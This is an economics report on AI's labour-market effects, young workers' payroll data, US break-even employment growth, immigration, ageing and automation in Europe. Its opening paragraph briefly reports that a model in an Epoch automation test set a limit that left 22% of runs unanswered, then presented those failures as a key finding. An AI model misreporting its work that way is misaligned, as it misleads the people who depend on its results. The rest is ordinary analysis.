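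A firm also saves little if somebody has to check and repair everything the model does. In October 2026, the two best models tested in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had handed it in. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

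Epoch had already removed basic chart-making from the test because a model could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Employment may therefore change little while models improve from poor to nearly good enough, then change quickly once they pass an employer's standard.

### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for over 26 million workers at American firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The study first appeared in August 2025, and the figures here come from the August 2026 revision unless stated otherwise.

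Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by Eloundou's scores for exposure to AI and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. They conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses across the economy.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others (89/110 ≈ 0.81). About half of that gap is jobs lost, and the rest is growth that did not happen.

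Comparing young workers in exposed occupations with those in less exposed ones accounts for changes that affected young people generally, such as employers becoming warier of hiring beginners. Comparing them with older workers in the same occupations accounts for changes that affected those occupations generally, such as a fall in demand for software. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%, so a general slump in exposed occupations cannot explain the gap. The cause must mainly affect young people in exposed work.

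The way people use AI also seems to matter. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude. An occupation one standard deviation higher on this measure of handing over tasks had about 10% lower employment growth at ages 22 to 25, and the effect shrinks with age. In occupations where people mostly work with Claude, young workers' employment did not fall, and employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew slightly faster. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved in the decline, although it relies on the users of one company's chatbot and on Claude's sorting of their conversations.

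Base pay followed much the same trend in occupations more and less exposed to AI. ADP's figures leave out bonuses and shares, which are largest in the most exposed jobs, so some pay cuts could fail to show up in the data.

### How the estimate changed

On the simple calculation above, the shortfall widened by 4 points, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The headline figure has risen more, from 13% in the August 2025 version to 16% in the November version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) and then to 19%. However, the first two headline figures came from a statistical model that compares groups of workers within the same firm, so they are not comparable with the last, which comes from the simple calculation.

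The within-firm result has weakened. About 30% of workers in the data had no job title, and the researchers have since filled in many of the missing titles from the same workers' other records. They also improved how they match jobs to exposure scores. With the original model settings, the estimated fall in employment for young workers in the most exposed fifth is now about 5%, compared with about 11% in the first version, and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the next most exposed fifth, the estimated fall is about 12%, slightly larger than before.

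Comparing workers within a firm removes the effect of anything that hits the whole firm, such as a fall in sales, so the weaker result counts against the argument. Oddly, the effect is larger in the second most exposed group than in the most exposed.

### Does the gap exist outside ADP?

ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, and 34% of the young workers in the sample were in professional services, information and finance in 2022, compared with 21.5% nationally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey. In the ADP data, young workers' employment growth between 2022 and 2024 was 13.2 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. In the national survey, the gap was 2.2 points, which is not significantly different from zero.

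The two sources agree on professional services, information and finance, where the gap is 23 points in ADP and 21 in the national survey. They disagree most about education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in the most exposed jobs doing much better than those in the least exposed. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. The gap is well established for white-collar industries, but the 19% estimate is probably too high for young Americans as a whole.

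Studies of the whole labour market find little sign that AI is reducing employment. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that exposure to AI was unrelated to changes in employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but the faster change began before AI spread. The researchers wrote for Brookings, a Washington research institute, that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed steady for 33 months. The Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between exposure and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

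These results are compatible with the payroll data. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. An 11% fall in employment among these exposed young workers removes at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, which would be hard to see in a national total.

The most precise null result comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a 2023 and 2024 survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Using chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time, so large effects would have been surprising. The survey covered people who already had jobs, and it ended before AI systems could carry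 out long tasks on their own, so it is weak evidence about beginners in 2026.

Two recent American studies of graduates have conflicting results. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

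The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) compares graduates by the subject they studied. Among those whose degrees were most exposed to AI, employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Both studies can be right, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop still counts as employed, and losses in a few subjects can disappear in an average over all graduates.

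Results for whole industries also conflict. Johnston and Makridis associate AI exposure with rising employment in a sector, whereas Tucker found less hiring of young people in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). Some of the trends Tucker found may have begun before the release.

### Other possible causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as correlations, and they tested several other explanations. The table shows the percentage-point difference in young workers' employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. Each row controls for a different feature of the occupations.

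| Held constant | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Job adverts in occupations exposed to AI started to fall in 2022, Iscenko and Curto Millet found. A review for Brookings explains that this timing fits higher interest rates better than AI, since the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. In January 2026 the Fed's business contacts also described AI's effect on employment as limited, although one IT firm had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

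Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. But their measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms and consultancies. The better reply is that the gap kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall.

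If firms were only correcting their overhiring of office workers during the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations would have stopped falling at around its old level. Relative to the least exposed occupations, it rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, returned to its old level by November 2022, and has since fallen about 17 points further. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations barely changes the result.

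The timing is still a problem for the AI explanation. Young workers began to fall behind at the start of 2023, when AI could do little of their work. On a standard test of fixing software faults, the best systems solved 4.4% of problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. Some firms may have held back hiring in anticipation of better AI, but AI more plausibly explains why the gap has widened since 2024 than why it first appeared.

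**Remote work.** Beginners learn by watching colleagues, so employers whose staff work from home may prefer experienced people. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), a study of online professional profiles and job adverts, found that the link between AI exposure and fewer junior hires largely disappeared after accounting for remote work. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people could do an occupation from home.

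Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's equation to the ADP data and got the opposite result. The link with AI grew stronger, and remote work no longer reduced junior hiring. The results may differ because Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young workers as junior, while Lambert and Schindler used a label for the seniority of the role. The gap also appears in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so remote work cannot be the whole explanation.

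Education is the most serious rival explanation, because controlling for the share of workers with degrees cuts the estimated effect of AI by at least half. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so recent graduates may be less well prepared. But AI may also be best at what people learn at university, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect. These two explanations are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, which suggests that less-prepared graduates are not the only cause.

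These figures are consistent with AI having reduced young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs by 5 to 18 points, or by less if other causes have been missed.

### Why beginners are the ones affected

Young workers in exposed occupations are being hired less often, rather than losing their jobs more often. In the ADP data, the rate at which they leave their jobs has fallen since 2022 at least as much as in less exposed occupations. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found in national data that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people take longer to find work. In California unemployment claims, however, Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

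Hiring has been slow across the whole American labour market, which explains much of the weak employment in occupations exposed to AI. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) find in *Aggregate or Structural?* that the chance of finding a job fell most for people with stable work histories in highly exposed occupations, but that less exposed workers account for about half of the total decline since mid-2023.

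Employers who need fewer people find it cheapest not to replace those who leave, as they did with routine jobs in Germany and the United States. AI may give them a further reason to hire fewer beginners. Beginners mostly offer knowledge from textbooks and courses, which language models have also absorbed, while experienced staff know things that nobody has written down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model score job descriptions for both kinds of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on experience. The result for young workers is not significant after controlling for degrees, so it is only weak support for this explanation.

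A cut in hiring shrinks the youngest age group by a much larger percentage than the whole workforce. Suppose an occupation hires 100 people aged 22 every year and they all stay for 40 years. It has 4,000 workers, of whom 400 are aged 22 to 25. If it starts hiring only 80 a year, after four years it has 320 workers in that age group, a fall of 20%, but its total workforce has shrunk by only 2%. After eight years the group aged 26 to 29 is also 20% smaller. The ADP data may show early signs of this spread to older workers. Employment of workers aged 26 to 30 grew about 5 to 6 points less in the two most exposed fifths of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, although only one of the two estimates is statistically significant.

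### When fewer young people are looking for work

The ADP gap is between groups of young workers, so a falling birth rate cannot explain it. But the birth rate affects how many graduates miss out on junior posts. If 100 graduates a year compete for 100 junior posts and employers cut the posts to 81, 19 graduates have to find something else. With 90 graduates a year from a smaller generation, only 9 do. If the number of 22-year-olds falls as fast as hiring, every graduate can still find a junior post.

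Japan, where births have fallen in most years since the mid-1970s, is closer to that position than the United States. American births peaked in 2007 and were about 16% lower in 2020, so without immigration the number of 22-year-olds will start to fall only after 2029, whereas hiring of young Americans has already dropped.

Young people turned away from exposed occupations can go into less exposed ones, where employment in their age group grew by 10%. Many of these are manual, cleaning or health care jobs, which ageing countries need filled. This helps employers who are short of staff, but the earnings losses among graduates with exposed degrees suggest that the people who move can lose income.

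Hiring fewer beginners also means having fewer experienced workers later. If a firm takes on 80 trainees instead of 100, at most 80 of them will have ten years' experience there a decade from now, and in an ageing country the firm will need them to replace a larger generation of retirees. Each firm can hope to hire people its rivals have trained, so none has much reason to train more than it needs today. Unless AI can do the experienced workers' jobs by then, employers will be competing for too few of them.

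## Are jobs disappearing faster than workers in the United States?

So far, American jobs have not disappeared faster than workers. Employers are adding few jobs, but the labour force has stopped growing, so the unemployment rate fell from about 4.6% in November 2025 to 4.0% a year later. Pay lagged behind prices over the same year, though, whereas a shortage of workers should make pay rise faster than prices.

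The United States is a good place to compare the two trends because both have changed quickly there. Unauthorised immigration went from a surge to a net outflow in about two years, just as employers were starting to use AI.

### The number of jobs needed each month

Several branches of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimate break-even employment growth, the monthly job gain that keeps the unemployment rate steady. At the Chicago Fed, Butcher, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Labor Market When Population Is a Moving Target*, start from this formula:

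trend payrolls = working-age population × trend participation rate × (1 − natural unemployment rate) × survey adjustment

The break-even figure is the monthly change in trend payrolls. The formula is the employment identity with long-run rates instead of current ones. The working-age population here means civilians aged 16 and over who live outside institutions such as prisons. The natural unemployment rate is the rate when an economy runs at full capacity without pushing up inflation. It is above zero because some people are always between jobs. The adjustment reconciles a survey of households, which counts people with jobs, including the self-employed, with a survey of employers, which counts people on payrolls and so counts somebody with two jobs twice.

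In October 2026 the US population aged 16 and over was 275.7 million, labor force participation was 61.9% and unemployment was 4.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly jobs report, *The Employment Situation* (2026). *Declining Immigration and an Aging Population Are Reducing Breakeven Employment Growth* (Mercan, 2025) uses a survey adjustment of 0.976. With current rates in place of the trends, multiplying the population by the participation rate, the employed share of the labor force (95.9%) and this adjustment gives about 159.7 million payroll jobs.

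Each extra 100,000 people aged 16 and over raise the break-even figure by about 58,000 jobs. A fall of 0.1 percentage points in participation over a year lowers it by about 22,000 jobs a month, because the change applies to the whole population in that age group.

Break-even growth is a net figure, and the monthly reports also show only the difference between jobs gained and jobs lost. If automation removed 1.5% of jobs a year, the rate assumed in the earlier example, American employers would have to create about 200,000 other jobs a month to keep payrolls flat.

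### Why the break-even figure collapsed

Economists at the Dallas and San Francisco Feds estimate that the country needed about 250,000 new jobs a month to keep unemployment from rising at the 2023 peak, but only about 10,000 in July 2025. The average for the last five months of 2025 was about −3,000, according to Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou in *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, which means that the country could lose about 3,000 jobs a month without unemployment rising.

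Researchers estimate that 548,000 more unauthorised immigrants left than arrived in 2025. That is about 50% more than the projection from the Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts the economy for Congress. The researchers count entries and enforced deportations from immigration court records, but they have to estimate how many people leave on their own, partly from the dates on which migrants from particular countries lost temporary protection from removal.

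Jobs seem to come and go with unauthorised workers. The San Francisco Fed's *Unauthorized Immigration Effects on Local Labor Markets* found that local employment rose by roughly one job for each unauthorised worker who arrived, and that the later slowdown in arrivals reduced employment most in construction and manufacturing. Employment would have fallen by less if local people had taken the jobs that immigrants would have done. Something similar happened on American farms when the bracero programme ended.

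Ageing reduces labour force growth more gradually. Mercan notes that the median American was 32.9 years old in 1990 and 39.1 in 2024, and that people over 55 are much less likely to be in the labour force. Immigration used to make up for this. Foreign-born workers are 19% of the labour force but have provided about half of its growth. Using the CBO's population forecast of September 2025, Mercan puts break-even job growth for 2026 at 77,000 a month, or 29,000 if net immigration is zero.

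The Federal Reserve Board's *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* (2026) separates population growth from long-run changes in participation. The participation trend, which mainly reflects ageing, took 0.45 percentage points off labour force growth in 2010 but only 0.11 points in 2026. Growth in the population aged 16 and over fell from 1.25% in 2023 to 0.15% in 2026. Ageing also slows population growth, because deaths rise and smaller generations turn 16, but this takes decades, so the sudden drop since 2023 is mostly due to lower immigration.

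Actual participation has also fallen, and economists disagree about how to treat that. Holding the participation rate constant, Cheremukhin and colleagues estimate about 30,000 jobs a month at the end of 2025, down from 160,000 in 2023. Slower population growth therefore explains about 130,000 of the fall from 250,000 to −3,000, and changes in participation explain roughly as much. Participation probably raised the 250,000 figure for 2023 because people were still returning to work after the pandemic.

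The Federal Reserve Board puts break-even growth at about 57,000 jobs a month in the last quarter of 2025, far above the Dallas estimate. Different immigration figures explain some of the gap. The rest comes from participation, because the Board uses the CBO's long-run trend, while Cheremukhin and colleagues use a rolling average of actual participation. If people stop looking for work because nobody is hiring, the rolling average soon falls, which lowers the break-even figure and makes weak hiring look normal. Cheremukhin and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell at the time how much of a fall in participation comes from economic conditions. A near-zero break-even figure therefore does not prove that the job market is healthy.

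### How uncertain the estimates are

Population is usually the most reliable part of the formula. In the 2010s, the Census Bureau's yearly revisions changed the working-age population by about 0.1% on average, but after 2020, statisticians repeatedly underestimated immigration. The Census Bureau first expected 268 million people aged 16 and over in early 2024, then raised the figure to 270 million. The CBO later put it at 271 million.

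Butcher and colleagues found that the choice of population estimate alone changed the break-even figure by up to 66,000 jobs a month, about 60% of the average monthly job gain since the pandemic. A difference of about 114,000 people a month in estimated population growth is enough to cause that change. Because early population estimates were too low, job growth in 2022 and 2023 seemed further above break-even than it was, although wages and vacancies also pointed to a strong labor market.

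Immigration is even harder to forecast. The CBO first projected 175,000 net arrivals a month for 2025, then cut that to 34,000. Projections for 2026 range from a net outflow of 77,000 people a month to a net inflow of 48,000. The St. Louis Fed's *Breakeven Employment Growth* (2026) converts this range into a break-even figure of 15,000 to 87,000 jobs.

Employ America, a research group that campaigns for full employment, estimated break-even job growth without using immigration estimates. It took actual payroll growth and subtracted the part that came from rising employment rates within each demographic group. The remainder is the growth needed to hold those rates steady. By this method, the break-even figure was between 100,000 and 200,000 jobs a month until 2025 and had fallen to about 10,000 by the end of that year. One weakness is that survey errors end up in the remainder. But the immigration-based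 estimates also show a sharp fall, and this agreement makes the fall much more credible than any single estimate of the break-even figure.

Private forecasters' estimates for 2026 are somewhat higher than the Fed Board's. Bank of America's researchers estimate about 20,000 jobs a month, and the forecasting firm Oxford Economics estimated about 50,000 in August (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Welcome to the new zero'*).

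| Source of estimate | Period | Break-even jobs a month |
|---|---|---|
| Cheremukhin and colleagues | 2023 peak | 250,000 |
| Cheremukhin and colleagues | August to December 2025 | −3,000 |
| Cheremukhin and colleagues, constant participation | End of 2025 | 30,000 |
| Federal Reserve Board | Last quarter of 2025 | 57,000 |
| Mercan | 2026 | 77,000 |
| St. Louis Fed | 2026 | 15,000 to 87,000 |
| Oxford Economics | August 2026 | 50,000 |
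| Bank of America | Late 2026 | 20,000 |
| Federal Reserve Board | Last quarter of 2026 | 5,000 |

### The jobs report of 4 December 2026

Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, although analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its earlier figures for September and October down by 78,000 jobs. Unemployment still fell from 4.1% to 4.0%. The labour force had shrunk by 178,000 in a month and by about 1 million in a year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

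In the household survey, employment rose by 22,000 and the labour force shrank by 178,000, so the number of unemployed people fell by 200,000. If those 178,000 people had kept looking for work without finding it, the unemployment rate would have stayed at 4.1%.

These monthly changes are too small to mean much. BLS considers a change in payrolls statistically significant only if it is at least about 122,000, so the gap between a loss of 6,000 and the expected gain of 90,000 could be sampling error. Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026) reports that, with break-even growth near zero, the Fed Board's economists expect payrolls to fall almost as often as they rise, and that losses of 100,000 in a month would not be unusual. The labour force figure varies even more. It grew by 485,000 in September and 421,000 in October, so after November's fall it was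 still about 730,000 larger than in August.

The change over a year is more informative, but some of it may be due to new population estimates rather than people deciding to stop working. The labour force fell from 171.6 million in November 2025 (BLS, 2025) to about 170.5 million a year later. That fall is only borderline statistically significant, since the threshold BLS uses is a change of roughly 0.9 to 1.1 million. Participation fell from 62.5% to 61.8%, but BLS reported in the autumn that it had shown little net change since January. Most of the fall in participation therefore seems to have come around the turn of the year, when BLS also adopts new population estimates.

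### Retirement, weak hiring or AI?

Economists disagree about the same report. Rainey quotes one who called it "awesomely strong", because almost everybody who wants a job has one, and another who called it "shockingly weak". In Marketplace's *Unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute says that people have given up looking or never started. Dana Peterson of The Conference Board points to retirement, slower immigration and deportations. Jasmine Tucker of the National Women's Law Center says that more than 250,000 women have left the labour force since January, partly because many childcare workers are immigrants and there are now fewer childcare places.

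Retirement and emigration explain only a small part of the fall in participation. The Fed Board's long-run trend implies a fall of about 0.07 percentage points a year, a tenth of the 0.7 points recorded. Emigration mostly reduces the population and the labour force together. Even if 548,000 people left in a year and all of them had been working, participation would fall by less than 0.1 points.

Discouraged workers cannot account for most of the missing million either. BLS uses the term for people who want a job and have looked in the past year, but have stopped because they believe there is no work for them. There were 448,000 in October, little changed since August. The definition is narrow, however. Someone who gave up 18 months ago is not counted, and 6 million people outside the labour force say they want a job.

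The unemployment rate cannot separate these causes because it leaves out anyone who stops looking for work, whatever the reason. Pay and vacancies are more useful, as is the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs, since few people that age have retired.

| Cause | Pay growth | Vacancies | Share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement and emigration | Speeds up | Rise | Steady |
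| Lack of childcare | Speeds up | Rise | Falls, mainly among mothers |
| Weak hiring, and people giving up because of it | Slows down | Fall | Falls |
| AI replacing workers | Slows down in exposed occupations | Fall in exposed occupations | Falls, first among the young |

The evidence suggests that the supply of workers and the demand for them have weakened together. Employ America found that 80.7% of people aged 25 to 54 had jobs in March 2026, the same as the 2024 average, even though payrolls had grown by only 22,000 a month over the previous year. This is consistent with retirement and lower immigration reducing the supply of workers. But average hourly pay rose by only 3% in the year to November, which Lichtenberg reports was the slowest growth since May 2021, while prices rose by 3.7%. Employers who were short of workers would be raising pay faster.

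People are also staying unemployed longer. About 28% of unemployed people had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share outside a recession since 1950, according to an economist at the job site Indeed whom Lichtenberg quotes. Employers are laying off few people but also hiring few, so the market feels bleak to unemployed people even though it feels stable to those with jobs. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation, which would slow hiring even without AI.

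AI was probably not the main cause of November's weak figure. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, more than any other industry Rainey lists, and AI can do little of the work in kitchens and hotels. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, partly because of investment in AI. Professional and business services, which employ many people whose work AI can do, had added 269,000 jobs in the year to October. The information industry, which includes software publishing, lost 33,000 jobs between August and October, but that total doesn't show which occupations shrank.

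Any displacement by AI that economists have measured so far also looks small beside the slowdown in population growth. If the fall in young workers' employment on ADP's payrolls applied to the whole country, it would amount to about 22,000 lost jobs a month since late 2022. By the Fed Board's estimates, break-even growth, the number of new jobs needed each month to keep unemployment steady, has fallen by about 160,000 since late 2023.

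### The official projection to 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment ten years ahead and updates the projection every year. It first projects the labour force by applying participation trends for each age group to a population forecast. It then uses a model of the whole economy to calculate what the country will produce and buy, assuming close to full employment in the final year. BLS divides the resulting jobs among industries and then among occupations. Analysts adjust an occupation's share of an industry's jobs where they expect technology to change it.

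Automation enters the projection mainly at the last stage, where it moves jobs between occupations. The projected total depends mostly on the labour force, so the projection assumes that automation will leave enough jobs and cannot be used to test whether it will.

The BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that employment will rise from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, a gain of 5.9 million jobs, or 3.5%, compared with 10.9% over the previous decade. The gain averages about 49,000 jobs a month, close to Mercan's break-even figure of 52,000 for 2034, as one would expect when the labour force determines total employment. The previous edition, for 2024 to 2034, projected a gain of 5.2 million, so another year of AI progress did not lower the projected gain.

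| Occupational group | Projected change in jobs, 2025 to 2035 |
|---|---|
| Health care support | +13.3% |
| Health care practitioners and technicians | +8.0% |
| Computer and mathematical | +7.3% |
| All occupations | +3.5% |
| Production | −0.4% |
| Sales | −1.4% |
| Office and administrative support | −4.0% |

Ageing creates many of the new jobs. Private health care and social assistance adds over 2.2 million, about 37% of the total. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports 847,300 more home health and personal care aides. BLS also expects demand for AI systems and consulting to help professional, scientific and technical services grow by 926,700 jobs.

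BLS expects the largest loss, 752,100 jobs, in office and administrative support, partly because of automation, including AI. The decline is slow compared with normal turnover. If 2.5% of these workers retire each year, as in the earlier example, employers could cut 4% of the jobs by not replacing about one retiree in six.

BLS makes such adjustments cautiously, for example when it has convincing evidence of lasting structural change. That is sensible for most technologies, but AI has improved so quickly that good evidence may come too late for the projection. If office and administrative support employment shrank by 20% instead of 4%, about 3 million more jobs would disappear, half the gain BLS projects for the whole economy. The labour force would be the same size, so those 3 million people would need other work, and the projection does not show how they would find it or what it would pay.

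### Forecasts from firms with something to sell

The forecasting firm Oxford Economics expects break-even job growth to reach zero in 2027 and turn slightly negative in 2028. Its economists call this a "jobless expansion" (Ma, 2026, *The labor market could become so backward*). They still expect payrolls to grow slightly, helped by health care, so unemployment would fall slowly. The forecast assumes that baby-boomer retirements peak between 2026 and 2029 and that President Trump's immigration policies last for the rest of his term, so a change in those policies would undo much of it.

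Lightcast, which sells labour-market data to employers, predicts a shortage of six million workers by 2032. Its announcement, *New "Demographic Drought" Report, The Rising Storm, Out Now* (2024), presents the firm's report as help for companies facing that shortage. Gudell (2026), chief economist at the job site Indeed, which employers pay to advertise vacancies, writes in *Aging Baby Boomers are America’s real labor problem, not AI* that the labour force could shrink by nearly six million by 2032.

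Indeed's figure is a fall in the number of workers, while Lightcast's is the gap between the number of workers employers will want and the number there will be, so neither figure confirms the other.

Indeed's figure implies losing about 80,000 workers a month, far more than Oxford Economics expects. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Monetary Policy in a Slow (to No) Growth Labor Market*, the CBO projects that the labour force will grow by 0.4% a year over the coming decade. That growth would add about 4 million workers by 2032, leaving the labour force about 10 million larger than Indeed's figure implies. Mercan's break-even figure for 2026 stays positive even with no net immigration, so a fall as large as Indeed's would need either a large and lasting net outflow of people or a sharp drop in participation.

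Lightcast's gap would last only if employers kept the same plans whatever happened to pay, but the growers who lost the braceros changed theirs. Lightcast published the figure in September 2024. Since then, more unauthorised immigrants have left than arrived, which would widen the gap, and AI has become able to carry out long tasks on its own, which may narrow it.

Commercial interest does not make these firms wrong, but Gudell's point about which jobs are short of workers is more useful than the headline number. The worst shortages are in health care, construction and skilled trades, while hiring has cooled in software and marketing, where AI can do more of the work. An office worker who loses a job can't become a nurse or an electrician without retraining and usually a licence.

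## Can machines do the work that ageing countries lack people for?

Machines can do some of the work, but they are better at office tasks than at care, nursing and construction, where ageing countries are often short of people. Even if automation removed as many jobs as ageing removes workers, shortages would therefore remain unless people changed occupation.

Suppose a country has 1,000 workers, of whom 300 work in offices, 200 in care and 500 in the rest of the economy. Over ten years the workforce shrinks by 10% in each group, and AI removes 100 office jobs. There are now 900 workers for 900 jobs, but offices have 270 workers for 200 jobs, care has 180 for 200, and the rest of the economy has 450 for 500. If nobody changes occupation, 70 people are out of work while 70 jobs are unfilled. If ageing also raises the number of carers needed from 200 to 220, 90 jobs are unfilled and 70 people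 are still out of work.

### How large is the gap?

The OECD expects the population aged 20 to 64 in its member countries to fall by 8% by 2060, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank. There will then be 52 people aged 65 and over for every 100 aged 20 to 64, almost three times as many as in 1980. The OECD calculates that if productivity keeps growing at its current rate, growth in output per person will slow from 1% a year in 2006–2019 to 0.6% a year in 2024–2060.

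The European Commission's *Long-term labour market implications of demographic changes in the EU* (2026) projects that the EU's population will peak at 453 million in 2029 and fall by 2%, to 445 million, by 2050. The Commission expects more women and older people to work, but not enough to offset the shrinking working-age population. For the euro area, Oxford Economics' *Little respite for Europe's ageing labour market* (2025) forecasts a 6% fall in the number of potential workers between 2029 and 2050. The EU and the euro area are not identical, but the figures suggest that the number of potential workers in Europe will fall about three times as fast as the number of consumers.

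A 6% fall over 21 years is only about 0.3% a year. If automation removed 1% of jobs a year, as in the country with 1,000 workers, it would remove jobs more than three times as fast as the workforce shrank. Europe's problem would then be finding machines that do the right jobs, rather than finding enough machines.

### Which jobs can machines take?

AI and robots can most easily replace workers in industries with young workforces, such as finance, according to the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Old workers, young machines* (Rees, 2026). Agriculture and health care employ many people and have older workforces, but leave less room for automation. Rees concludes that machines could offset the economic effects of an ageing workforce, depending on which industries are ageing.

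Jobs with less room for automation can still be partly automated. Tomato growers replaced the braceros with a machine, and health care involves a lot of office work. Suppose nurses spend a fifth of each shift on records and AI halves that. Their time with patients would rise from 80% to 90% of the shift, so 89 nutses could give as much bedside care as 100 did before, without automating any of the care itself.

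The OECD has also compared what current AI can do with what each occupation requires. The gap is smallest in office and administrative support, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. It is larger in jobs that rely on judgement, dealing with people or varied physical work. The measure shows potential exposure to AI and does not predict job losses.

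Workers' exposure to AI depends on their age as well as their industry. André and Schief (2026), in *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, distinguish automation from augmentation, in which AI helps a worker do a task. Exposure to automation falls rapidly with age, because experience tends to complement AI. Combined exposure to automation and augmentation is highest in mid-career, although this pattern is weaker after accounting for education, occupation and country. An ageing workforce has fewer people at the ages when AI affects their work most, so a country may gain less from AI at the time it needs the gain.

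AI has already eased labour shortages in some industries. *How do structural trends affect labour shortages and mismatch?* (Dorville, Filippucci and Marcolin, 2025) covers 34 sectors in 26 OECD countries and measures shortages by labour market tightness, the number of vacancies per unemployed person. AI that replaces workers reduced shortages, whereas digital technology in general increased them. Ageing also increased them, but only over time.

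That study covers 2010 to 2019, before the spread of language models, so today's AI could have a larger effect. But easing a labour shortage in one industry does not fill vacancies in another. The OECD's *From symptoms to solutions* reports that shortages were still high in health care and information technology at the end of 2024. AI that writes code can ease the shortage in information technology but does little for the one in health care.

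### Europe in 2060, with and without automation

Marois, Potančoková and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Labour Market Imbalances and Skill Mismatch Under Demographic Change*, simulated the lives of individual Europeans up to 2060, including their schooling, migration and work. They assumed that each EU country would keep its 2010–2019 average number of jobs per resident. In their projection, the population hardly changes, so jobs fall by only 4%, from 207 million to 198 million, while the labour force falls by 17%, from 207 million to 173 million.

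| Skill level of job | Jobs in 2060 | Filled | Vacant | Share vacant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 108.6m | 100.3m | 8.3m | 8% |
| Medium | 72.2m | 56.9m | 15.3m | 21% |
| Low | 17.0m | 10.5m | 6.5m | 39% |
| All | 197.8m | 167.7m | 30.1m | 15% |

In the same year, about 30 million people are unemployed or in jobs below their level of education. Marois and colleagues therefore describe the problem as a mismatch rather than an overall shortage of workers. Their numbers support this only in part. About 5 million of the 30 million are unemployed, and if all of them found jobs, 25 million jobs would still be vacant. The overqualified people already have jobs, so moving one of them into a better job fills one vacancy and opens another.

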